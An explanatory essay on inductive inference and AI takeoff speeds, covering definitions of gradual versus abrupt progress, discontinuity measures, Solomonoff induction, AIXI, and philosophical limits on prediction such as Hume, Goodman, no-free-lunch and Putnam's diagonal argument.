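# Whether progress toward general machine reasoning will be gradual or abrupt, and why inductive inference is hard

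## What inductive inference is, and what gradual and abrupt progress mean

Inductive inference is drawing conclusions about unseen cases, or about the rule behind the data, from a limited set of observations. A physicist does it when fitting a law to measurements, and a child does it when working out what a word means after hearing it a few times. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, does it when it learns from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. Many researchers think inductive inference is the core technical problem in building a machine with general intelligence, one that can reason about any subject a person can. If they are right, the course of AI progress depends a good deal on what makes induction hard and whether researchers overcome that difficulty gradually or abruptly.

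### Induction and deduction

In a deductive inference, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If all ravens are black and this bird is a raven, then this bird is black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* defines inductive inferences as those that go from the observed to the unobserved, or to general laws. Someone who has seen a thousand black ravens might infer that all ravens are black, but could still see a white one tomorrow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that true premises do not guarantee a true inductive conclusion because the conclusion has more content than the premises.

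A short sequence shows the difficulty. Someone reads out 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and asks for the next number. Most people answer 32, because each number doubles the one before. But the numbers may count something else. Mark some points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line (a chord), and count the regions inside, placing the points so that no three chords cross at the same spot. One point leaves 1 region, two points give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. Six give 31. For n points the number of regions is

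1 + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

The disc starts as one region. Each chord adds one region (the middle term), and each crossing of two chords adds another (the last term). Six points have 15 chords and 15 crossings, so they give 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 regions. Seven, eight and nine points give 57, 99 and 163 regions, whereas doubling would give 64, 128 and 256.

Both rules fit the five observations exactly, as do infinitely many others. We can deduce 32 from the doubling rule and 31 from the geometry, but we can't deduce which rule is correct from the observations. Anyone who answers must rely on something besides the data, such as a preference for simple rules or a suspicion about who is asking. The formal theory represents this as a prior, the weight a predictor gives to each hypothesis before it sees any data. (A predictor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to the next observation,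 given those so far.) If a predictor considers only these two rules and starts with odds of nine to one in favour of doubling, its odds are still nine to one after all five numbers, because both rules imply all five. The sixth number then settles the question at once, because it can match only one of the rules.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare inductive reasoning with deduction. An inductive reasoner applies Bayes' rule (the formula for revising probabilities given evidence) to a prior to get new degrees of belief, much as a mathematician applies a rule of inference to axioms to get theorems. Bayes' rule is as mechanical as logic, so the difficulty lies in the prior. The reasoner needs some way to choose it, and the number of hypotheses that deserve some weight may be enormous.

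### What prediction does for an agent

For most of their treatise, Rathmanner and Hutter treat induction as prediction. Someone deciding what to do cares about future observations, because no decision can change past ones. (A future observation may concern the past, as when a historian waits for an archive to open.) They argue that other inductive tasks, such as sorting objects into categories or fitting a curve to points, can be framed as predicting the next item in a sequence. On this view, whether a person believes in doubling or in chords matters in practice only through the forecasts that follow. They grant that people like to have a model they can understand, and claim only that good decisions need the forecasts.

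An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, so it needs a goal as well as forecasts. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, getting soaked causes 10 units of annoyance, and carrying an umbrella causes 2. Leaving the umbrella at home then causes 3 units on average, so it is worth carrying. At a 10% chance of rain, that average falls to 1, so it is better to leave the umbrella at home. A person who enjoys getting wet would leave it there whatever the forecast. Most decisions are also part of a sequence, so the agent has to plan. A chess player who could foresee an opponent's reply to any move would still have to search through lines of play to find a good one.

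Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be just optimal induction combined with optimal decision making. The discussion below relies only on the weaker claim that better prediction makes an agent more capable if it has goals and can plan. A machine without goals or the ability to plan could therefore predict extremely well and still have little effect on the world, which matters when people try to measure progress.

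### Four questions in the word "takeoff"

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, but they have not agreed on what makes a takeoff fast. The reference page at LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, contrasts a soft takeoff, over years or decades, with a hard one, over minutes, days or months. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines slow takeoffs as lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. A six-month takeoff is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

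A more serious problem than the choice of labels is that the same word covers four separate questions: how much calendar time the process takes, whether it contains jumps, whether one project or many carry it out, and what quantity people are discussing.

People most often confuse calendar time with jumps. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a "slow" takeoff, by which he means a continuous one. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon objected that listeners will think "slow" means a long wait. Raemon weakly expects smooth progress to finish sooner, because moderately good AI would already be helping to build better AI years before the end. If progress were sharp, AI would contribute little to its own development until late. Raemon proposed the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead, which are better.

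Progress can be extremely fast without any jump. Suppose, for illustration, that ability rises steadily with the computation used to train a system, that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and that AI far beyond human ability takes 10³⁴. If developers triple their training computation every year, about thirteen months separate the two. Ability rises steadily throughout, without any new discovery, but from the outside the world has changed in little more than a year. Feedback can have a similar effect. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for evidence about AI, discusses this in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with the general ability described above.) The group considers a loop in which each improvement in AI speeds up the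 next. It notes that such a loop strictly involves no discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though people living through it might not notice the difference.

The number of projects involved is a separate question from whether progress comes in jumps, though the two are connected. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) links them in its opening, which contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy. AI Impacts thinks that a single party could arguably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else only through some large discontinuity. But researchers might publish a breakthrough that a dozen companies adopt within weeks, or one company with most of the world's computing power might draw steadily ahead through ordinary improvements. In the early debates, the answers to these questions tended to come together,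 so one word could cover them all, which may be how it came to have so many meanings. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Scott Alexander, recalls that in 2008 the economist Robin Hanson predicted gradual progress, with many inventors building on each other's work over decades, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted a very fast rise lasting somewhere between a few hours and a few years.

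Calling progress gradual or abrupt also requires choosing what to measure. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. Measures of capability include test scores and prediction error. Researchers often measure prediction error with log loss, the number of bits a predictor needs to encode what actually happened (lower is better). Economic effects also depend on regulation and on how quickly businesses change their habits.

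The same history can look smooth on one of these measures and abrupt on another. Alexander, explaining Yudkowsky's position, imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, the only sign is a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a real case from aviation. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-holding ocean liner a few years later, but only for a few hundred feet. Aircraft kept getting faster, but this did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane finally had the range to cross without stopping. It flew at about four times the best liner's speed, so a single flight added more than a century's worth of progress to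 the record.

A claim that progress is gradual or abrupt means little unless it specifies a measure, preferably one chosen in advance. Someone who chooses the measure afterwards can make almost any history look smooth, and a measure with a threshold can make steady progress look abrupt.

### Two working definitions

Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output currently takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so a takeoff can count as "slow" even if the economy is growing that fast and is about to grow much faster. He expects a slow takeoff because he thinks somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first.

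Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for times in history when gross world product doubled in n years without having previously doubled in 4n years or less. He found two apparent cases, both ancient. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Another case most likely occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for such early periods are very rough, but they suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by Christiano's test and that farming may not have been.

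The definition can be checked, but it does not detect jumps. The LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple calculation. It assumes that AI can do any work a person can, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from about 1% to 100% of human output. That alone almost doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

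If AI output instead quadruples every year, the same arithmetic shows that the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals half of human output, and the total goes from 1.5 to 3. In the preceding four years AI added only about 50% to the economy, and normal human growth does not make up the difference. The takeoff is now fast, even though AI output has followed a regular exponential curve. The model leaves out a good deal, especially how people and AI make each other more productive, which would spread the growth over a longer period. But it explains how Christiano, commenting in the same discussion, could raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50% without coming to expect a leap. He placed almost all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff.

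For leaps the better tool is AI Impacts' measure of a discontinuity: a single step in a measured trend, sized by how many years of earlier progress it equals. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a worked example. A quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and it took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. As a formula:

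size = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed.

The group counts steps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and steps of more than 100 years as large. Nuclear weapons, measured by energy per weight of explosive, were a step of around 7,000 years.

Chess programs provide a much smaller case. AI Impacts first illustrated the idea with ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. The ratings showed a step in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a fuller analysis by AI Impacts, instead found a four-year step in 2008, in a record that was otherwise very regular from 1984 to 2018. Part of the step came from faster test computers, which the association had introduced at about the time that a strong new program, Rybka 3, overtook its predecessor. Other rating lists, which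 kept their old hardware, also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, so some of the gain was real progress in chess programming.

The measure depends on a judgment about how the earlier trend would have continued. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on the steeper curve that warships of the period had been following. The measure also doesn't work for a quantity that starts from zero, since any first step is then infinitely large, and AI Impacts set such cases aside. A step is also different from a lasting change of pace, though Grace notes that several of the steps in her collection look like the first sign of a faster trend, which matters for predicting what comes next.

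### Many obstacles or one

The dispute about AI is mostly about jumps in capability, and it depends on why induction is hard. The sequence of five numbers had two candidate rules. A machine that learns from the world faces vastly more, and it has to find good ones with limited data and computing power. This may be hard for a great many separate reasons, each needing its own remedy. In that case, every advance lowers prediction error a little, and progress is gradual even if it is quick. The participants in a 2011 exchange looked to data compression as a precedent for such progress. Alternatively, there may be a compact method for finding the rule behind the data that needs little computing power and that nobody has discovered yet. That would be a key insight, a single idea that would by itself make general machine reasoning possible. Its discoverers could run it at once on existing computers,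 whose unused potential is called an overhang, and capability might depart from its old trend within months.

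## The ideal predictor: Solomonoff induction

In the early 1960s, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out a compact method that could find the rule behind the data if computing power were unlimited. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated induction as sequence prediction and proposed a prior based on the lengths of computer programs. He admitted in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results, but he and others later proved that the method predicts extremely well. No computer can carry it out exactly, so it serves mainly as a standard for judging predictors that computers can run.

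### A weighted vote among programs

The hypotheses in Solomonoff induction are all the programs for a universal computer, an idealised machine with unlimited memory that can run any program. The doubling rule is a short program, and the rule that counts the regions of a circle is a slightly longer one. Before any data arrive, a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, the chance that ℓ tosses of a fair coin (heads for 1, tails for 0) would produce it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the nine-to-one preference for doubling in the earlier example corresponds to a program about three bits shorter.

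After each observation, the predictor removes every program whose output contradicts the data. The other programs keep their weights. The probability of a given next symbol is then the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print that symbol next.

Suppose only four programs exist, with the invented lengths below, and the data arrives one bit at a time as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.

| Program | Output | Length | Weight | Contradicted by |
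|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 00000… | 3 bits | 8/64 | second bit |
| Repeat 01 | 01010… | 4 bits | 4/64 | nothing |
| Repeat 011 | 01101… | 5 bits | 2/64 | third bit |
| Print 0101, then 1 forever | 01011… | 6 bits | 1/64 | fifth bit |

All four programs start with 0, so the predictor gives a 0 probability of 100% for the first bit. For the second bit, the program that prints only zeros has 8 of the 15 units of weight, which leaves a probability of 7/15, or 47%, for a 1. The second bit is 1, which rules out that program. The probability that the third bit is 0 is then 5/7, or 71%. It is 0, which rules out "repeat 011". The two remaining programs agree on the fourth bit but disagree on the fifth. The shorter one predicts 0 and has four times the weight of the longer one, so a 0 has probability 80%. The fifth bit is 0, which leaves only the alternating program.

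The full method does the same with infinitely many programs. Write M(x) for the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the string x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is

M(x1) ÷ (M(x0) + M(x1)).

M(x) includes programs that print x and then compute forever without printing anything more. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), excludes these programs by using the denominator above instead of M(x). Programs can also output probabilities rather than definite bits, so the method covers dice and weather as well as sequences that follow a fixed rule.

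*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) describes the result as a combination of old ideas. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, William of Ockham preferred simple explanations, and Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. The paper also shows why it helps to keep the less likely explanations. Suppose a coin comes up heads either one time in three or two times in three, and the evidence makes the lower figure twice as likely as the higher. Someone who used only the likelier figure would put the chance of heads at 1/3. The right forecast is the weighted average, 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

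### How little data the method needs

The guarantee for Solomonoff induction depends on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity, because a program of a few dozen bits can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. Vitányi recounts in *A General System for Machine Learning* that Solomonoff came to the idea of Kolmogorov complexity as a by-product of his work on induction. The quantity is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who reached the same idea independently in 1963–64. Solomonoff's publications received little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968, according to Gács and Vitányi (2011) in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*.

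The four-program example contains the main step of the proof. The predictor assigned probabilities of 1, 7/15, 5/7, 1 and 4/5 to the five bits that occurred. Their product is 4/15, which is the alternating program's share of the weight at the start. In general, each probability is the fraction of the remaining weight that survives one observation, so the product is the fraction that survives them all. The true program always survives, so the product can't fall below that program's starting share. In the full method, this means the product is always at least 2^−K, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true source. Log loss is the negative logarithm (base 2) of the product, so the predictor's total log loss on a sequence with a fixed rule is at most K bits, however long the sequence is.

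The predictor can therefore make only a limited number of mistakes. Whenever it favours the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit of log loss. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor can make at most 100 mistakes in total. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 mistakes per bit of program, derived from a more general result that also covers random sources.

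With random sources, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will make mistakes, so the fair comparison is with that forecaster. Solomonoff's convergence theorem makes it. Let P be the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, and let μ be the true probability. Then, averaged over the sequences that the source might produce,

expected total of (P − μ)² ≤ (K ln 2) ÷ 2,

where the total runs over every bit of an endless sequence. (Solomonoff's exact constant depends on the choice of universal computer, and K ln 2 is an approximation to it.) For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. On average, then, no more than about 34,700 of the predictor's infinitely many forecasts can be off by a tenth or more.

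So the data needed grow only in proportion to the length of the source's description, even though the predictor starts with infinitely many rival hypotheses. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that, with unlimited time, Solomonoff induction solves extrapolation once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generated it. Leike's thesis gives a similar limit for mistakes. If a source has a complexity of 100 bits and an informed forecaster makes a million mistakes, Solomonoff's predictor should make at most about 23,700 more, an increase of 2.4%.

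This guarantee limits the total error, but not when the errors occur. Solomonoff imagines asking the predictor algebra questions until its errors become small, and then switching to linguistics. The errors will jump. A source that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so the theorem allows more total error. Even on a simple sequence, the predictor never becomes quite certain. After 999,999 ones in a row, the hypothesis "print a million minus one ones, then zeros" still fits the data, and its description is fairly short because a million is a round number. Leike notes in his thesis that the final approach to certainty is, in one sense, slower than any computable function.

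The guarantee is also weaker when only part of a sequence follows a rule. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) considers strings such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every second bit copies the one before and the others can be anything. Earlier work had shown that the predictor's errors on the copied bits shrink to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some computable patterns of this general kind, the errors still add up to infinity. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but the bound they prove grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, whereas the bound for a fully rule-governed sequence grows linearly. The difficulty arises when the unpatterned bits follow no computable rule, not even a statistical one. If they were coin tosses, the whole string would have a short probabilistic description and the ordinary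 theorem would apply.

### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Log loss is also the size of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, turns any predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. Before reading each bit, it divides the current interval in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1. It then reads the bit and keeps the matching part. After the last bit, it writes down a binary number inside the final interval. Picking out an interval of width w takes about −log₂(w) bits, so narrower intervals need more digits. The decoder runs the same predictor, makes the same divisions, and recovers each bit by checking which part contains the number.

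A bit that the predictor assigned probability p therefore adds −log₂(p) bits to the file. If the predictor assigns probability 0.9 to every bit that occurs, each one adds 0.152 bits, and a thousand of them add 152 bits, plus a bit or two to finish the code. A predictor that always assigns probability 0.5 does not compress the data.

Overconfidence makes the compressed file longer. Suppose a predictor always assigns probability 0.9 to the bit it rates more likely, and is right nine times in ten. Each miss adds 3.32 bits, and the thousand bits compress to about 469 bits. If it assigned 0.99 with the same accuracy, each miss would add 6.64 bits and the file would take about 677 bits.

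A good compressor can also be turned into a predictor. To predict the next bit, we compress the data once with a 0 added to the end and once with a 1. If the version ending in 0 comes out three bits shorter, we treat 0 as eight times as likely. Solomonoff's predictor does roughly this with Kolmogorov complexity in place of the compressor's file size, giving more weight to the continuation that leaves the whole string with the shortest description. The match is not exact, because the predictor adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the data instead of using only the shortest. Vitányi and Li prove that compression still leads to optimal prediction in almost all cases.

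Solomonoff's predictor would compress a rule-governed string to about K bits, where K is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the string. The same method is therefore at or very near the best possible performance in both prediction and compression. Real predictors fall short of it, and anyone can compare them by measuring their log loss on the same text. People debating whether progress will be gradual or abrupt can thus fix at least one measure in advance.

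### From a predictor to an agent

A perfect predictor has no goals and makes no plans. Marcus Hutter, co-author of the treatise on universal induction, added both in AIXI, a theoretical agent built on Solomonoff's method. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, explains how it works. At each step the agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in actions and return observations and rewards. As before, it weights them by length and discards those that contradict its experience. It then calculates the average future reward of every possible plan under the remaining programs, takes the first action of the best plan, and repeats the process once it receives the next observation and reward.

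AIXI therefore explores without being instructed to. Suppose button A always gives a reward of 1. Button B gives either 0 every time or 3 every time, and the programs that imply 3 have a quarter of the weight. With one press left, B's expected reward is 0.75, so AIXI presses A. With ten presses left, AIXI tries B once and then keeps pressing whichever button is better. This plan gives a total reward of 30 with probability 1/4 and 9 with probability 3/4, an average of 14.25, whereas pressing A throughout gives 10. Once AIXI knows what B gives, it stops experimenting because there is no further value in it.

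AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent can expect more reward on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A specialist may still do better in a particular environment. The definition also requires a choice of how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. And because AIXI is not itself a computable program, it can't consider environments that contain itself or another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that recent work has extended the theory to agents that can. They also cite results suggesting that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, which supports the idea that induction is the core of the problem.

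Hutter and Shane Legg, another author of the DeepMind report, turned this notion of optimality into a measure of intelligence. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is

sum over all computable environments of 2^−K × V,

where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity and V is the reward that the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Imagine just three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits and hence weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. A specialist that performs perfectly in the most complex one and fails in the others scores 0.016. A generalist that earns half the available reward everywhere scores 0.164, about ten times as much. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

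Nobody can compute the score. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this one. They use the score mainly to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum that extends well beyond the human level. They think the score rises smoothly with computing power if the algorithms are ideal, but that a real system's abilities on particular tasks may improve unevenly. This leaves open how researchers would find better algorithms and whether those algorithms would arrive gradually.

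### Physics from a falling apple

Since Solomonoff induction needs so little data, one might expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to learn almost everything from very few observations. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After about seven weeks they have sent 4.2 million bits, roughly half a megabyte. Scientists realize that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The second and third pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the fourth the scientists have worked out most of the alien physics.

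Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading theory, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one bit of data can, on average, eliminate no more than half of the remaining probability. But a few million bits would allow a few million halvings, and he points to Solomonoff induction as evidence that this limit is far beyond anything people achieve.

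The main reply is *could a superintelligence deduce*, published in 2023 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It agrees that the first few frames would rule out a huge number of possible worlds and might reveal solid objects moving in three dimensions. After that, the returns diminish quickly because most of the data are redundant. A 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on contains hardly any more information than a picture from a toy camera. Three frames give three positions for the apple, just enough to calculate one acceleration, and many theories explain a constant downward acceleration. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally.

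In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but nothing in the frames shows this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. If left undisturbed, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The evidence that separated Einstein's theory from Newton's was even fainter in everyday terms, and included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal also illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics, so anyone who deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

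In Solomonoff's formalism, Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true in one sense, because every computable theory has some weight before the first frame arrives. The disagreement is about whether the frames raise that weight relative to the theory's rivals. To the precision of a webcam, relativity, Newtonian gravity and a bare rule of constant acceleration all imply the same positions for the apple. The frames therefore do not change the odds between them, just as the first five numbers did not change the odds between doubling and chords, and the bare rule stays ahead because its program is shortest. The convergence theorem does not favor relativity either, since it guarantees only good forecasts, and the bare rule forecasts the apple's fall well.

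Yudkowsky's best answer is that a frame contains much more than the apple's position. The colours, the shadows and the shape of a leaf all depend on physics, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power could exploit even the faintest correlation. If relativity takes 500 bits more to state than the bare rule, it would become the more probable hypothesis if it shortened the description of everything else in the frames by more than 500 bits. A webcam frame can hold several million bits, so this is not impossible, but neither Yudkowsky nor anyone else has shown where the saving would come from. On the evidence so far, titotal has the stronger argument about relativity, but not about Yudkowsky's broader point that people extract much less from their data than they could.

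*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simpler case. Someone says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female. No amount of intelligence can determine the third sibling's sex from that sentence, although a family photograph might reveal it. The author adds that even when the answer is in the data, extracting it can take an impractical amount of computation.

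For gravity, the equivalent of the photograph was Henry Cavendish's laboratory experiment in the 1790s. He measured the attraction between objects using heavy lead balls, a delicate balance that turned by a tiny angle, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. A machine that reasoned perfectly might think of that experiment much sooner than people did, but it would still have to build the apparatus and wait for the balance to move.

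## Why no predictor can be right about every world

Solomonoff's guarantee covers only worlds that a program could generate, and no computer can run his method. Both restrictions come from the problem of induction itself rather than from his particular design. Long before computers existed, philosophers doubted that anyone could justify induction, and since the 1960s mathematicians have proved several theorems about what predictors can't do. A key insight into machine reasoning would have to be consistent with those theorems, so we might be able to use them to learn whether one is possible.

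### Hume and Goodman

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies our belief that the patterns we have observed will continue. Logic can't justify it, because there is no contradiction in the sun failing to rise tomorrow. The fact that past patterns have usually continued can't justify it either, because treating that fact as evidence about the future already assumes that observed patterns will continue.

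In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a further difficulty. Even if we grant that patterns continue, we still have to decide which ones. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, say the start of 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that emeralds not examined before 2030 are green, and the second that they are blue.

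Grue seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a date. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030, otherwise green) would find "green" artificial for the same reason, since they would have to define it as "grue if examined before 2030, otherwise bleen".

Solomonoff's prior gives green a higher probability than grue only if green has the shorter program, and that depends on the universal computer. If the computer had grue among its built-in instructions, grue would get the higher probability. Defenders of the method reply that any universal computer can imitate any other with a program of fixed length, so enough data will outweigh the difference between them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that this is true for any two computers chosen in advance, but that for any given sequence we can choose computers that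 make the difference as large as we like.

### Counting every possible world

Hume's problem has a modern counterpart that we can check by counting. A rule that takes three bits and returns one has eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. It can return either 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Suppose a learner sees that the output is 0 for the inputs 000, 001, 010 and 011, and 1 for 100. The rule "copy the first bit" fits all five outputs and returns 1 for the three remaining inputs.

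But eight of the 256 rules fit those five outputs, one for each way of filling in the other three. Whatever the learner guesses, one of the eight rules matches all three guesses, three match two of them, three match one, and one matches none. On average the learner gets 1.5 out of 3 right, or 50%. A learner that guessed three zeros, against the apparent pattern, would do just as well. Showing the learner seven outputs would not help either, because two rules would still fit, and they would give different outputs for the eighth.

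David Wolpert proved the general result, known as a "no free lunch" theorem, in 1996. If all yes-or-no classification problems count equally, every learner averages 50% accuracy on cases it has not seen.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, object that counting all possible worlds equally treats the actual world as a random draw from them, when almost all of them have no pattern to learn. A random string of bits has no more than about a one-in-a-million chance of having a description at least 21 bits shorter than itself. Real data are much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to label images and rows of tables, then used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the data sets, the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than the labels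 alone.

They also found that networks tend to favour simple patterns. Networks designed for images still learned well from tables about advertising clicks and airline delays, which have no spatial structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave far higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions. Even untrained networks with random settings had some of this preference.

The three-bit example shows how much it can matter when the rules are not counted equally. Suppose one problem in ten is "copy the first bit" and the others are drawn at random from the 256 rules. A learner that sees the five outputs above and keeps copying the first bit will now be right about 89% of the time on the remaining inputs.

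This is a good answer to Wolpert's theorem but not to Hume. Our evidence that real data are compressible comes only from data already collected, and we have to assume that future data will be similar. Sterkenburg's more practical reservation is that every computable predictor favours simplicity under some way of describing the data, so calling a network biased towards simplicity explains little until someone works out which patterns it favours and where that preference fails.

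### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable predictor can succeed even in all the worlds that have a pattern, meaning those that some program could generate. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam argued that such a logic should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He then showed that no logic can meet both conditions.

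The proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it:

1. Ask the predictor how likely the next bit is to be 0 or 1.
2. Write down the bit it considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie.
3. Show it the sequence so far and repeat.

The predictor never gives the bit that actually comes next more than a 50% chance. Its log loss is therefore at least one bit per symbol, no better than giving every bit a 50% chance, however much of the sequence it sees. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and applying step 2. Anyone who had that program could predict every bit with certainty.

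A simple predictor dates back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace. After n bits, of which k were ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of being 1. We always write the bit with the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so we write 0. It then falls to 1/3, so we write 1. That produces another tie, so we write 0, and the probability becomes 2/5, so we write 1. The sequence follows a simple pattern, alternating 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Yet the predictor's log loss on the first ten bits is 11.4 bits, while giving every bit a probability of 1/2 would produce a log loss of 10 bits.

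We could add a rule for detecting alternation, but the improved predictor would still be computable, so the same three steps would produce a new sequence that defeats it. The same would happen after each further improvement.

These sequences are contrived, because a world that produced one would have to contain something equivalent to a working copy of the predictor. Falling apples contain nothing like that, but an opponent in a game might if the opponent had obtained the predictor's code.

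### How Solomonoff's predictor escapes

Combining all the computable predictors in one weighted vote does not get around Putnam's argument. The vote would learn every computable sequence, so Putnam's proof implies that no program can carry it out. The difficulty is listing the predictors. A program can list all programs, but some of them run forever without making a prediction, and no general procedure can identify all of those.

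Solomonoff's method includes every program, even those that get stuck. A computer can approach M(x), the total weight of programs whose output begins with x, by running all the programs for longer and longer and adding each one's weight when it prints x. This estimate never falls. But a prediction is a ratio of such totals, so its estimate may rise or fall as more programs print something, and the computer can't determine how close the estimate is to the true value.

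This is why Putnam's construction does not work on Solomonoff's predictor. Step 2 requires finding which bit the predictor gives the lower probability, and no program can always do that. The defeating sequence still exists, but no program generates it, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can even approach the predictions steadily from below. A program that could do this could write ones until it confirmed that the predictor gave another 1 more than a 50% chance, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. The predictor would be wrong at every 0, although the sequence is computable, and that contradicts Solomonoff's guarantee.

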